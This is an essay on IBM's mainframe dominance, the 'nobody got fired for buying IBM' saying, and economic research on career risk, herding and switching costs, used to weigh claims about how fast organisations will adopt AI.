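# "Nobody Got Fired for Buying IBM": Cautious Buyers, the Fall of a Dominant Firm, and What the Case Says About the Speed of AI Adoption

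## IBM's dominance and the saying about buying from it

"Nobody ever got fired for buying IBM" is a saying from the American computer trade. It means that a manager who buys from the best-known supplier will not be blamed if the equipment disappoints. International Business Machines (IBM) led the world market for large business computers from the 1960s, and its customers' habit of choosing the established supplier to avoid blame can be called the safe-vendor norm.

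IBM lost its lead in the 1980s and early 1990s. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) now cite its customers' caution and its decline to argue that organisations will adopt AI slowly. Whether the history supports that argument depends partly on what IBM sold and why its customers found it so hard to refuse.

### What a mainframe did

A mainframe is a large central computer that runs an organisation's core records and transactions. In a 1960s bank, it held the customers' balances. Clerks recorded the day's cheques and deposits on punched cards or magnetic tape, and overnight the machine processed the whole batch, updated each account and printed the statements. This method, called batch processing, was still the usual one in the United States in 1973.

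Airlines needed answers faster than that, because two agents in different cities must not sell the same seat. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with R. Blair Smith* (1980), a former IBM salesman recalled his chance meeting with C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines. IBM and American later built Sabre, a reservation system that agents could consult while the customer waited. By 1973 Continental Airlines had four IBM mainframes. Their programs quoted fares, issued tickets, assigned seats, tracked lost property and took bookings up to 340 days ahead. Other programs handled purchasing and stock.

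A company that put this much work on one machine had to choose it more carefully than it chose ordinary equipment. When an airline's mainframe broke, the airline could not sell tickets, while a broken typewriter stopped only one typist. Everybody in the building also knew which manager had recommended the mainframe.

### How IBM sold it

IBM already knew these customers. For decades it had rented tabulating machines, which sorted and added up information punched into cards, to clients including government offices, railways, insurers and banks. When electronic computers appeared after the Second World War, IBM was therefore an incumbent, a firm that already leads its market when a new technology arrives. (An entrant is a firm new to the market, with no older business to protect.) Some of IBM's older managers urged caution about computers. Younger engineers wanted to build them, and so did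 Thomas Watson Jr., whose father had run the company since 1914. Military contracts paid for much of the early research, which made the decision much less risky. IBM kept its lead through that change, although people now cite it as the standard example of an incumbent's fall.

Most customers leased their mainframes and paid monthly, even after a 1956 settlement with the US Justice Department required IBM to offer its machines for sale at competitive prices. Until 1969 the rent also covered software. A manager who signed with IBM therefore got hardware, software and maintenance from one company, and had only that company to call when something went wrong. The person who answered was likely to know the customer's business, because IBM trained its sales staff to study how each customer handled information. IBM also invited customers to its factories and laboratories. It had fewer than 150 sales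 offices in the early 1950s and eventually had well over 500 in the United States alone, plus several hundred abroad.

The one large weakness in this arrangement was that, around 1960, IBM was selling several ranges of computer that could not run each other's programs. A customer who outgrew a small machine had to rewrite its software for a bigger IBM machine, and could just as well rewrite it for a competitor's.

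IBM responded with System/360, a line of five compatible computers and about 150 related devices and software products, which it announced in April 1964. According to *Defining American Greatness*, a historical column on IBM in Communications of the ACM, the largest of the first models had about 500 times the memory of the smallest and roughly 20 times its processing power, yet all of them accepted the same instructions. IBM had reportedly budgeted $5 billion for the project, twice its annual revenue. Watson Jr. later wrote that in 1965 the company came within a few weeks of needing emergency loans to pay its staff.

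The gamble paid off. IBM kept its later mainframes compatible with System/360, so for decades customers could move to bigger and newer machines without rewriting their programs, provided they stayed with IBM. But IBM had great difficulty with the operating system, the basic software that was supposed to run on every model. Fred Brooks's book about it, *The Mythical Man-Month*, became a founding text of software engineering. The managers who made the supposedly safe choice in 1964 were ordering machines whose software did not yet work.

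### IBM and the BUNCH

In the 1960s people in the trade called IBM and its main competitors "IBM and the Seven Dwarfs." General Electric, a much larger company than IBM, sold its computer business to Honeywell in 1970, and RCA sold its own to Sperry, the owner of UNIVAC, in 1971. That left Burroughs, UNIVAC, NCR, Control Data and Honeywell, whose initials spell BUNCH. Reason's *IBM* (1974), an article in an American libertarian magazine, put the number of major mainframe makers, including IBM, at about half a dozen.

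IBM held between 70 and 80 per cent of the mainframe market in almost every industrialised country, and its dominance lasted into the 1980s. In 1984 the research firm International Data Corporation expected the BUNCH, IBM's five main American mainframe rivals, to take less than $2 billion of that year's $11.4 billion in mainframe sales, or under 18 per cent, and IBM to take most of the rest.

These figures depend on how the market is defined. Reason's *Trustbusting for Fun & Profit* used a much wider definition that included leasing companies and the service bureaus that processed other firms' data for a fee. By that definition, IBM's competitors rose from 11 to 1,757 in the eighteen years to 1970, and its share fell from 68 to 38 per cent. In the antitrust cases of the time, IBM's lawyers argued for a broad definition and the government for a narrow one.

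The narrow figure is probably the better guide to the saying, since a bank that wanted its own central computer in 1970 had only a few makers to choose from. But the wide figure includes the new kinds of supplier that were multiplying around IBM while it looked unbeatable, which the mainframe share leaves out. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), for example, started in 1957 as a maker of components and built a large new market in minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes.

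The departures of General Electric and RCA from the computer business also gave customers a good reason to prefer IBM for their organisations' sake. A company that installed an RCA computer in 1970 learned a year later that RCA was leaving the business. An owner spending his own money, with no boss to fear, would have had the same reason to choose IBM.

### Where the saying comes from

In print, the saying is more recent than the situation it describes. The earliest dated use listed in Popik's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold* is from the first half of 1978, in the trade magazine *Mini-Micro Systems*. The magazine already called it "the conventional wisdom", so people must have been repeating it for some time. In March 1985 the *Dallas Morning News* described it as a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to around 1965, though a round number in a newspaper is weak evidence.

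Advertisements by IBM's rivals give some support to the earlier date. In 1967 Honeywell warned buyers against choosing a computer merely because it was "politically safe". The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *Honeywell computers advertisement* (1967) says that Honeywell was mocking the slogan about IBM. That explanation is the museum's own and does not show that the slogan was in print in 1967, but the advertisement does show that Honeywell expected readers to recognise the idea. Honeywell may have made the same point several years earlier, though in headlines that do not name IBM. The museum's *Honeywell magazine advertisements* include one from *Fortune* of January 1963 that begins "There's a little bit of chicken", and another headed "Picking a computer is no time for pussyfooting".

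No IBM advertisement is known to have used the phrase. IP Glossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM [computers]* repeats an allegation that IBM's salesmen used it in conversation when a customer was leaning towards a competitor, and says the closest published slogan was "we sell a good night's sleep". Some people credit the line to the elder Thomas Watson. In *In memorium*, a message to a computing history mailing list, Horsfall (2018) reported finding no hard evidence for this and asked if anyone else had any. Watson died in 1956, when IBM had been selling computers for only a few years.

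The early uses of the saying that Popik collected come mostly from IBM's competitors, journalists and authors. An Wang, whose company competed with IBM in office computers, quoted it in his autobiography as the essence of a "security blanket syndrome". Honeywell was also a competitor. A salesman who has just lost an order to IBM would rather believe that the customer was timid than that IBM's offer was better. A Syracuse newspaper in 1991 attributed the saying to the accountants and information managers of corporate America, but no buyer in Popik's list explains their own purchase this way. The saying is therefore good evidence of what the trade believed about buyers, but only second-hand evidence of why they bought.

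The saying did not stay attached to IBM. In November 1995 the magazine *Datamation* wrote that, for desktop machines, one could honestly say nobody ever got fired for buying Microsoft. In 1999 a contributor to an internet discussion group listed a succession of safe choices, from IBM through Unix and Oracle to Microsoft's Windows NT, and asked what would come next. During the 2008 financial crisis a columnist applied the saying to gold. The norm of choosing a safe vendor therefore outlived IBM's lead, as buyers, or at least the people who wrote about them, came to see another company as the safe choice.

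### Fear, uncertainty and doubt

IBM's competitors accused it of selling through "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a phrase soon shortened to FUD. The phrase was older, but Gene Amdahl was the first to use it in the computer trade's sense, in 1975, to describe what IBM's sales staff made his potential customers feel. Amdahl had been the chief architect of IBM's System/360 before he left and founded Amdahl Corporation in 1970 to make mainframes compatible with IBM's. Because his machines could run the programs that customers had written for IBM's, one of the main practical objections to leaving IBM did not apply, and worry made up a larger share of the remaining reasons to stay.

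In 1973 an anonymous critic described what such selling allegedly involved. By this account, IBM's staff passed around press articles that disparaged Honeywell's products, and the same articles turned up in Nebraska and in Oakland, California. When a state or city government was about to choose another supplier, IBM would recommend a review by outside experts and suggest drawing up a long-range plan first, although it had not suggested a plan when the same government acquired IBM equipment. In Framingham, Massachusetts, a five-person advisory committee actually made the choice, and its members included one IBM employee, one former IBM employee and one user who favoured IBM.

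The critic's most serious charge was that IBM's salesmen influenced hiring. Executives who knew little about computers often asked the local IBM salesman to suggest candidates for data-processing manager, and a manager known for replacing IBM equipment could not expect to be suggested. In Delaware, someone reportedly told the state's director of data processing that his decision to buy from another company had ended his career there. He later left the state's service, though the account does not establish why.

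These are one hostile writer's allegations, and some of the tactics (asking for a plan, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*) are hard to tell from ordinary salesmanship. But if the charge about jobs is even partly right, the saying understates the pressure on buyers to choose IBM. It means only that choosing IBM was safe, while the critic claimed that choosing another company could damage a buyer's career and that IBM contributed to the damage.

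### The argument about AI

The argument that people now draw from all this has five premises:

1. Buyers chose IBM in order to avoid blame.
2. This caution slowed the spread of better technology.
3. The same caution brought down the firms that embodied it.
4. The process took decades.
5. The adoption of AI will resemble it.

Premises 1 and 2 are about customers, but premise 3 is about a supplier, and the phrase "the same caution" obscures the difference. A bank's data-processing manager who renews an IBM lease is protecting their job, or perhaps the bank, while an IBM executive who holds back a cheap small computer is protecting sales of expensive large ones. The manager's caution was good for IBM because it kept the rent coming in. Anyone who argues that customers' timidity led to IBM's fall has to explain how a habit that brought IBM so much business also ruined it. They also have to account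 for IBM's decision in 1964 to stake twice its annual revenue on a product that made its existing machines obsolete.

Premise 2 could be true even if premise 1 is false, if customers stayed with IBM because rewriting their programs would have cost too much. "The process" in premise 4 could mean either IBM's decline or the spread of the smaller computers that took over much of the mainframe's work. The difference matters because a supplier can lose its lead long before most organisations have finished adopting whatever replaced its product.

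The argument circulates in commentary, usually in fragments, and has no canonical author. Friedman makes the part about AI in *enterprises will be slow to adopt*, which attributes the slowness of large companies to liability, regulation, old software and political risk. He thinks they are "slow for a reason", a kinder view of them than the saying implies. 0x4d44 draws a quite different lesson from the same industry in *Cruise ship to scrap heap*, which treats the end of DEC as a preview of what AI will do to established firms. In 1988 DEC was the second-largest computer company in the world and chartered a cruise ship to house guests at its annual conference in Cannes. By 1990 it was struggling, in 1992 its founder was out, and in 1998 Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought what remained.

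## Why a buyer may prefer the supplier nobody will question

The argument's first premise is that buyers chose IBM to avoid blame, although they knew of something better. A sensible manager may do this, not just a cowardly or incompetent one, if the manager's job depends on something other than what the organisation gains.

Career risk is the harm that a decision may do to the decision-maker's own job or reputation. Nearly every large purchase carries some, but it changes what the organisation buys only when a manager thinks one product is better for the organisation and orders another because it is safer for their career. A data-processing manager who thought IBM's machine was the best for the bank was not acting on career risk, even if they also welcomed the safety.

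### A worked example

Suppose an established product works 80 per cent of the time and a new one 90 per cent. For the organisation, a working system is worth 1 and a failed one is worth −1, whichever product it is. The organisation can expect 0.6 from the established product (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1) and 0.8 from the new one, so it should buy the new one.

The manager has different stakes. Success is worth 1 with either product. A failure with the established product costs the manager 1, because colleagues put it down to bad luck. A failure with the new product costs 10, because everybody remembers who insisted on it. The manager's expected payoffs are:

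- established product: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6
- new product: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

The manager buys the established product, and the organisation gets a system that is twice as likely to fail.

To see what drives this, write *p* for the established product's chance of success and *q* for the new one's. Let *c* be what a failure with the established product costs the manager, and *d* what a failure with the new one costs. If success is worth 1 either way, the manager buys the established product when

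*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *q* − (1 − *q*)*d*

which is the same as

(1 − *q*)*d* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *q* − *p*.

The left side is the extra punishment the manager can expect from choosing the new product, and the right side is the new product's extra chance of success. With success chances of 80 and 90 per cent, the condition becomes *d* > 1 + 2*c*. So when *c* is 1, the manager buys the established product if the penalty for failing with the new one is more than 3. If the employer cut that penalty from 10 to 2, the manager would choose the new product, because its expected payoff would rise to 0.7. The employer could also leave that penalty at 10 and raise the one for failing with the established product above 4.5. If *c* and *d* are equal, the manager prefers the new product however severe the penalties are, because it fails less often.

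A good enough product can also overcome the penalty. At the original penalties of 1 and 10, the manager switches to the new product once it works more than about 96.4 per cent of the time. This kind of career risk therefore delays a better product but does not keep it out permanently, provided the product keeps improving.

The manager may also buy nothing. If doing nothing is worth 0, it is better than the new product at −0.1 but worse than the established product at 0.6. A manager who would order a new kind of machine from IBM might therefore refuse the same kind from an entrant and do without one until IBM made it. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, treats this sort of inaction as part of the problem in government, where an official who fears a personal loss may make a different decision or do nothing.

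The penalties of 1 and 10 are invented, and people's general dislike of blame does not explain the gap between them. ScienceBlog described experiments in which Steffel and two colleagues asked people to imagine booking a hotel for a business trip. Participants were more likely to hand the choice to an office manager when the room was for their boss than when it was for themselves, especially if the only options were unappealing two-star hotels. Steffel attributed this partly to people caring more about avoiding blame than about getting credit. That would make both *c* and *d* large compared with the value of success, but for the worse product to sell, something must also make *d* much larger than *c*.

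### Failing in company

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known claim that people are judged more harshly for unusual failures, and he made it about investors. *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) describes an investor who buys for the long term and ignores what everybody else is buying. Keynes thought this investor would get the most criticism wherever a committee, a board or a bank manages the money. If he succeeded, that would only confirm the general belief that he was rash, and if he failed, he would receive little mercy. Keynes called it worldly wisdom that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

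Taken literally, Keynes's remark goes much further than the worked example, in which a manager still gains 1 by succeeding with the new product and loses 1 by failing with the established one. If an unusual success left a manager worse off than an ordinary failure, nobody with a boss would choose the new product, even if it never failed. Some managers bought from Honeywell and Burroughs, so the remark is probably an exaggeration, at least for computers. Keynes also didn't explain why a sensible employer would judge people this way.

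Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found a reason that applies even when the employer is fair. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest, and each has some private information for or against it. Some managers are able and others are not, but nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Only able managers' information helps predict the outcome. Employers revise their opinion of each manager's ability after seeing what both managers do and how the investment turns out, and the managers care only about that opinion.

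The result depends on able managers having related information. In her lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) says that they observe "a piece of the same truth", while less able managers observe unrelated noise. Able managers therefore tend to agree, and when something unforeseeable makes one of them wrong, it usually makes other able managers wrong too.

Suppose the first manager invests, but the second has information against investing. If the second manager declines, employers learn that the two had different information, which suggests that at least one of them was working from noise. If the second manager also invests and the investment fails, employers see that both made the same mistake, as two able managers might easily have done. Each loses less reputation than a manager who was wrong alone. So the second manager ignores the private information and copies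 the first. Scharfstein and Stein call this inefficient for society, though rational for managers concerned about their reputations.

In a comment on that paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy even if able people's mistakes have nothing to do with one another. Some invented figures show how:

- Half of all managers are able. An able manager's information is right 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else's is right half the time.
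- An employer who sees a manager make the right call will therefore put the chance that this manager is able at 62 per cent. After a wrong call, the figure is 29 per cent.
- The investment starts with a 60 per cent chance of success. The first manager finds good signs and invests. The second finds bad signs, which cancel out the first manager's good ones and leave the chance at 60 per cent.

If employers take each decision at face value, the second manager can expect their estimate of the manager to end up at 48 per cent after investing and 42 per cent after declining. The manager invests because investing is more likely to look right afterwards. But if success earns the company 1 and failure costs it 2, the company should expect to lose 0.2 at these odds, and would have declined if it had known what the second manager knew. By the same reasoning, a computer supplier with a good name could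 win orders even from managers whose own tests of its machines had gone badly.

People may also copy each other even when their careers are not at risk. In what Ottaviani and Sørensen call statistical herding, investors spend their own money and can see what earlier investors did. Once enough of them have made the same choice, their example outweighs anything one newcomer has found out, so the newcomer sensibly follows. A bank's owner who noticed that most other banks had IBM mainframes had some evidence that IBM was good, but it was weaker than it looked, since many of those banks may have been copying too. The two kinds of herding involve completely different incentives but in some cases lead to identical choices, so IBM's 70 to 80 per cent share of the mainframe market is compatible with either.

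In these models, managers can herd toward the new product as well as the older one. If the first few managers buy the new one, the rest may copy them, and a manager who holds back then has to explain why. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) gives an example from the years before the 2008 financial crisis, in which a manager who thinks an investment is overvalued buys it anyway because everyone else is buying. So career risk makes managers conform, but whether it also makes them slow, as the argument's second premise requires, depends on what other managers are doing.

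### Which managers take the new option

In the herding models, the popular choice is whatever the first manager chose. Zwiebel's *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995) instead starts from an industry that already has a standard way of doing things, an assumption closer to IBM's position in the 1960s and 1970s.

Employers in this model judge managers by comparing them with other managers, because projects of the same kind share some of their problems. When the operating system for System/360 did not work, for example, a company could see that other IBM customers had the same trouble and that its own manager was not to blame. A manager who had bought from a small supplier had far fewer other customers to point to. The comparison is therefore more accurate for managers who follow the standard. Zwiebel shows that most managers may, as a result, refuse even an innovation that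 "stochastically dominates" the standard, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of performance and more likely to reach some.

Very able and very weak managers are more likely to accept a new product than average ones. For example, a firm might dismiss any manager who scores below 40. Luck moves the results by up to 20 points either way with both products, and the new product adds 5 points to every result. The firm can correct for most of the luck with the standard product by looking at everybody else's results, which leaves an error of at most 5 points, but it cannot correct for any of the luck with the new product.

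| Manager's ability | Score with the standard product | Score with the new product |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 to 85 | 65 to 105 |
| 50 | 45 to 55 | 35 to 75 |
| 30 | 25 to 35 | 15 to 55 |

The average manager, at 50, is certain to keep the job with the standard product but could lose it with the new one. The manager at 80 will keep the job with either product and may as well take the extra 5 points. The manager at 30 is certain to lose the job if the comparison is accurate, and can keep it only if the comparison is inaccurate.

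If computer buyers behaved like this, an entrant's first customers would have included some of the worst-run computer departments as well as some of the best-run. Some of those early installations would have failed for reasons that had little to do with the product, but the failures would still have frightened managers whose departments fell between those extremes.

### How often managers admit to it

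These models show that career risk can lead reasonable people to buy the worse product. The most direct evidence of how often this happens comes from asking managers.

Artinger and colleagues surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They call a decision defensive when a manager thinks one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses a second-best option for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the previous twelve months had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent reported five or more. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

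The researchers consider 2.5 a low estimate, because people tend to underreport defensive decisions and because senior managers who feared bad answers may not have passed the invitation down. But the question may also have raised the number, because it began by telling participants that such decisions were frequent, and because "a defensive component" is a looser test than choosing the second-best option. Even if the figure is accurate, about three-quarters of the important decisions were not defensive.

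The participants' examples are more informative than the average. Of the 298 relevant ones, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept an unsuitable senior member of the team until the end of his term, and some of the team's services stalled for 16 months. Another 19 per cent were about giving in to pressure from superiors. When asked about causes, 11 per cent of participants mentioned fear, mainly other people's, but none of the examples was about somebody who was overly afraid. Similarly, the people who repeated the saying about IBM were nearly always explaining somebody else's purchase.

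In one of the examples, a manager had stayed with an outside IT support firm despite its very bad service, hoping that it would improve, and admitted that "we should have made the effort" to find another. The researchers classified this as lack of motivation, though readers of a trade magazine could easily mistake the same story for a case of the safe-vendor norm.

The survey gives some support to the idea that penalties matter. Managers whose teams tried to learn from failures rather than find a culprit reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and the same people supplied both answers. A statistical model that included all of the survey's main measures accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation between managers.

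*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect because it reports an experiment, in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined a leader who did not seem authentic with low psychological safety, which means that people in a team cannot safely admit mistakes or raise problems. An authentic leader made up for low psychological safety, but made no further difference where the team was already safe. The researchers estimated that defensive decisions caused the organisation to miss opportunities worth 10.8 per cent of its annual revenue, though they describe this as a first estimate.

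Wanting to serve the public may not do much to keep managers from making defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) reports no significant direct relationship between the two in a survey of 144 German public financial managers, though a sample of this size could miss a modest effect.

None of these studies is about how managers choose a supplier, and all of them date from decades after IBM's dominance. They make it believable that some of IBM's customers bought defensively, but give no reason to think most did.

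### The case that IBM was the better buy

The worked example assumed that a failure does the organisation the same harm whichever product fails. Without that assumption, buying from IBM can be prudent for the organisation too. Suppose a failed IBM installation means a few bad months while IBM's engineers fix it, a loss of 1. A failure with a small supplier means that the supplier has gone out of business and the customer must rewrite its programs for another machine, a loss of 10. The organisation's expected payoffs are then 0.6 from IBM and −0.1 from the small supplier, the same as the frightened manager's. An outsider who knew only that the small supplier's machines worked more often would wrongly conclude that the buyer chose IBM out of fear.

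Mainframes fitted this description quite well. A customer in 1965 could compare prices and processing speeds before signing, but could not test how a machine would run programs that the customer's own staff had not written yet, or how quickly an engineer would turn up three years later. The best guide was how the supplier had treated similar customers, and IBM had served such customers for decades. The customer was also choosing several years of service, so a faster computer from a competitor could still be the worse purchase.

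The size of the possible loss matters too. An airline that cannot take bookings may not survive long enough to benefit from a better average. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although on average it costs them more than it pays out. A shareholder with stakes in fifty airlines might want each to gamble on the 90 per cent product, but an airline with only one reservation system could reasonably refuse.

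Buyers who worried that a supplier might not last were also right about General Electric and RCA. Other makers took over the two companies' computer businesses, so customers did not lose everything, but nobody who signed with RCA in 1969 could have counted on that.

This reading does not mean that every IBM order was wise. In 1964, customers who relied on IBM's record ordered System/360 before its operating system worked. Prudence can also hold back better technology, as fear can, because a new supplier cannot build a record if every customer waits for it to have one.

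### How to tell fear from prudence

We would expect IBM to have had a large market share, loyal customers and a reputation for safety whether buyers were afraid of blame or IBM was simply the better buy. But if the blame buyers faced for a bad purchase changed while the product stayed the same, we would expect their choices to change only if they had been buying out of fear.

One test would compare companies of similar size, in the same trade and with the same work for a computer to do, where either the owner or a salaried manager chose the machine. If career risk drove the choice, owners should have bought from Honeywell or Burroughs noticeably more often than managers did. If IBM was the better buy, both groups should have chosen it about equally often. A similar test could compare one company's choices before and after its board takes formal responsibility for choosing the supplier. The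 2025 scenario experiment, which varied the team and the leader to see how decisions changed, follows the same logic.

The manager's own ranking would also be useful. If the manager ranked Honeywell first in the evaluation papers but then ordered from IBM without new information, the purchase was defensive by Artinger and colleagues' definition. A ranking with IBM first is weaker evidence of prudence, because a nervous manager can write the evaluation to fit the decision. The same manager may also have had both motives. Many probably believed that IBM was the better choice and were relieved that nobody would question it.

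A customer's loyalty is very weak evidence of either motive. A bank with ten years of programs written for IBM's machines would have needed a lot of money, time and retraining to move to another supplier. This switching cost could have kept it with IBM even if its managers were fearless and thought IBM's machines mediocre. Purchase records show who bought what, and sometimes what the buyer already owned, but they seldom show who would have been blamed for a failure. Statistical studies of computer purchases are therefore limited in what they can show about fear.

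## What computer buyers' records show about caution and switching costs

A bank that renewed its IBM lease in 1975 may have done so because its manager feared blame, because of switching costs, or because it had no clear idea how to run its branches on a different kind of system. Economists have had some success in telling these reasons apart by comparing customers who owned different machines and used them for different work.

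### What it cost to change computers

Although the manager takes the blame for a failure, the organisation pays the switching cost. That cost depends on the organisation's installed base, the equipment and software it already owns and uses. A newly founded bank had no programs to rewrite, so it could choose any maker's computer.

Rewriting the programs is often only part of the work. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use the word co-invention for the changes that users must devise before they benefit from a new technology. For example, a bank that wants its telephone staff to settle customers' complaints during the call needs a computer that can show them the account. It must also decide who may correct a balance, rewrite several job descriptions and change what the branches do. A computer maker cannot supply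 all of this, and another bank's solution may not fit.

Switching costs were large, and buyers were bad at estimating them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, examined six competitive purchases in which a government computer centre had to convert its programs. The centres also had to retrain staff, run the old and new computers together for a while and sometimes alter the building to hold both. GAO (1980) found that all six had underestimated the time and cost of converting their software. A centre might go through a conversion only once in eight years, and by then the people who remembered the last one had often left.

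In three of the six cases, the existing supplier was not really available, because it did not bid, no longer made computers or failed to qualify. In two of the other three, the existing supplier would have won if the agency had properly counted the cost of conversion. Those two agencies therefore left their suppliers too readily, the opposite of the mistake that the saying about IBM describes. Six cases are too few to show how common this was, but GAO estimated in 1977 that the federal government spent more than $450 million a year on converting programs.

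### Federal purchases in the 1970s

The same government kept inventories of its computers, and Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, used them to study which suppliers its offices returned to. He identified each office's new mainframes between 1972 and 1983 by comparing inventories from consecutive years. He included only ordinary commercial models, and only offices whose earlier systems, if any, all came from one maker.

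Greenstein then estimated the chance that an office would choose each of five makers: Burroughs, Control Data, Honeywell, IBM and Univac. His model, a multinomial logit, gives every maker a score for every purchase. The score depends on what the office already owned, what kind of system it wanted and which part of the government it belonged to. If *u* is a maker's score, then

probability of choosing maker *j* = exp(*u*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*u*) over all five makers.

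Adding 1 to one maker's score therefore multiplies its odds against any rival by about 2.7.

In the main sample of 559 purchases, a maker's odds of being chosen were 5.6 times as high if it had already supplied the office with a system, which added 1.73 to its score. The amount the office had spent with that maker, or the computing power it had bought, made no consistent difference. This would make sense if most of the switching cost was a one-time cost, such as learning a new operating system, that did not grow with each extra machine.

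IBM was an exception. Offices that had only IBM systems bought from IBM again 56 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Univac's customers and 84 per cent for Honeywell's. But in surveys of private companies, about 90 per cent of IBM's users stayed with it, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for other makers.

Much of the explanation lay in which IBM machine the office had. Many offices still had 1400-series computers, which IBM had sold before System/360. Their programs could run on the newer machines only through emulation, in which the new computer imitates the old one, and government auditors considered that a poor long-term solution. Once Greenstein accounted for this, having supplied the existing system added 2.84 to the score of a maker other than IBM. It added about 1.89 to IBM's score if the office had a System/360 or its compatible successor, System/370, and nothing if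 the office had only older IBM machines (the estimates sum to −0.47). The first two figures are uncertain enough that Greenstein treated them as roughly equal. He concluded that compatibility influenced the choice as much as having bought from the supplier before.

This counts against the view that customers stayed with IBM because of its name. The name was just as reassuring to an official replacing a 1400 as to one replacing a 360. But an official replacing a 1400 had to convert the programs whichever maker won, and in those cases IBM had no detectable advantage from being the existing supplier.

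Federal offices were an odd place to look for the safe-vendor norm, though, because an official who chose IBM might have gotten into trouble. A 1965 law put their computer purchases under central supervision, and people in the trade widely believed that its sponsor, Congressman Jack Brooks, held up orders for IBM equipment. Greenstein thought that incompatible machines probably mattered more than any bias against IBM, but he could not rule out such a bias from his data. He also warned that a customer may return to a supplier simply because the last computer was good, and that no one can tell this apart from a reluctance to pay for conversion using purchase records alone.

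Agencies also placed some orders without competitive bidding. In *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, Greenstein (1995) found that an agency's long experience with its supplier, or any experience with IBM, helped predict whether it invited competing bids or dealt with a single supplier.

Buyers had some control over how hard it would be to change suppliers. According to *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (Greenstein, 1997), most of the switching cost came from operating systems and application software, and buyers with foresight knew that their everyday programming habits would affect it. A manager may have had good reasons to let programmers use one maker's special features, but doing so made switching more expensive later.

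### How much IBM's name was worth

The best statistical evidence that IBM's name itself attracted buyers comes from sales to all kinds of customer. Tam and Hui (2001), in *A Choice Model for the Selection of Computer Vendors*, used American sales figures from 1965 to 1993 to estimate how a maker's market share depended on its average price, the number of models it offered, the number of its machines already in use and its brand. Among mainframe makers, the number of models and the brand had statistically significant effects, but price and machines in use did not. Nearly every other maker sold less than IBM would have with the same prices, number of models and machines in use.

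The estimates imply that if Unisys, formed by the merger of Burroughs and Sperry, had matched IBM on the other three measures, it would have sold about 18 mainframes for every 100 of IBM's before 1980, and about 36 from 1980 on. In minicomputers, IBM's advantage over DEC and Hewlett-Packard was no longer statistically significant in the later period.

Tam and Hui quote the saying about IBM to illustrate their result, but their term "brand" covers every lasting trait of a supplier that their other measures miss. That includes the quality of its machines and its relationship with customers, and would also include fear of blame or engineers who arrived faster than anybody else's. Their result on installed base is compatible with Greenstein's because they counted all of a maker's machines across the whole market, while the cost of switching depends on the programs an individual customer has.

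### Client/server computing

The buyers discussed so far were choosing between one mainframe and another. From about 1990, buyers had to decide whether to replace their mainframes with client/server computing, in which networks of personal computers and smaller shared machines do the same work.

When a payroll clerk adds a new employee on a traditional system, the clerk types at a terminal that can do little more than pass characters to the mainframe. The mainframe checks the entry, updates the personnel file and later prints the pay cheque, while doing the same for everybody else in the company. On a client/server system, the clerk uses a personal computer, the client, which displays the form and checks the entry itself. It then sends a request over the network to a more powerful machine, the server, which stores and updates the file.

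Mainframes were powerful and reliable but hard to use and slow to change. A sales manager who wanted to know which salespeople were behind a fall in sales in the West might have to ask the computing department and wait. Many users badly wanted a system that combined the mainframe's strength with the personal computer's convenience, and in the late 1980s technologists expected companies to move to one quickly.

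In the early years of client/server systems, it was hard for a company to buy basic programming tools for them or to make a network as secure and dependable as a mainframe. Most computing departments employed programmers who knew mainframes, and programmers who knew client/server systems usually cost more. Many of these problems had eased by the mid-1990s, but client/server systems were still better than mainframes for some purposes and worse for others.

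### Customers who bought neither

Customers first responded to client/server systems by buying less mainframe capacity. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) compared more than 10,000 American mainframe sites in 1984–86 with a similar number in 1989–91. A site was roughly one computing centre with its own senior manager. The share of sites that made a lasting increase in their mainframe capacity fell from 33 per cent in the earlier period to 25 per cent in the later one, although hardly any had yet moved real work to client/server systems.

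The recession of the time explains part of this, but computing budgets kept growing. After allowing for the recession, Bresnahan and Greenstein calculated that there were over 1,400 fewer mainframe projects across the country than expected. Customers were waiting, and in the meantime they left some of their needs unmet.

Waiting made sense because companies could recover so little of the money they spent. In earlier work, Bresnahan and Greenstein had estimated that companies treated about four-fifths of the cost of a large computing project as sunk, meaning that they could not get it back if they changed their minds. Companies could resell the computer but not the programming and installation. Those came to no more than about a third of the cost, so Bresnahan and Greenstein attributed much of the remaining sunk cost to the disruption of changing how people worked.

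Sites doing scientific calculations waited most. If scientific programs made up 50 percentage points more of a site's software, it added 6.2 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a measure of computing power) less mainframe capacity than it otherwise would have. The average expansion at the time was a little over 8 MIPS. Sites that ran very large databases on very large mainframes waited least and kept buying, so IBM and its rivals lost sales but kept their most dependent customers. Sites with a lot of software from their mainframe's maker were no more reluctant to wait than others.

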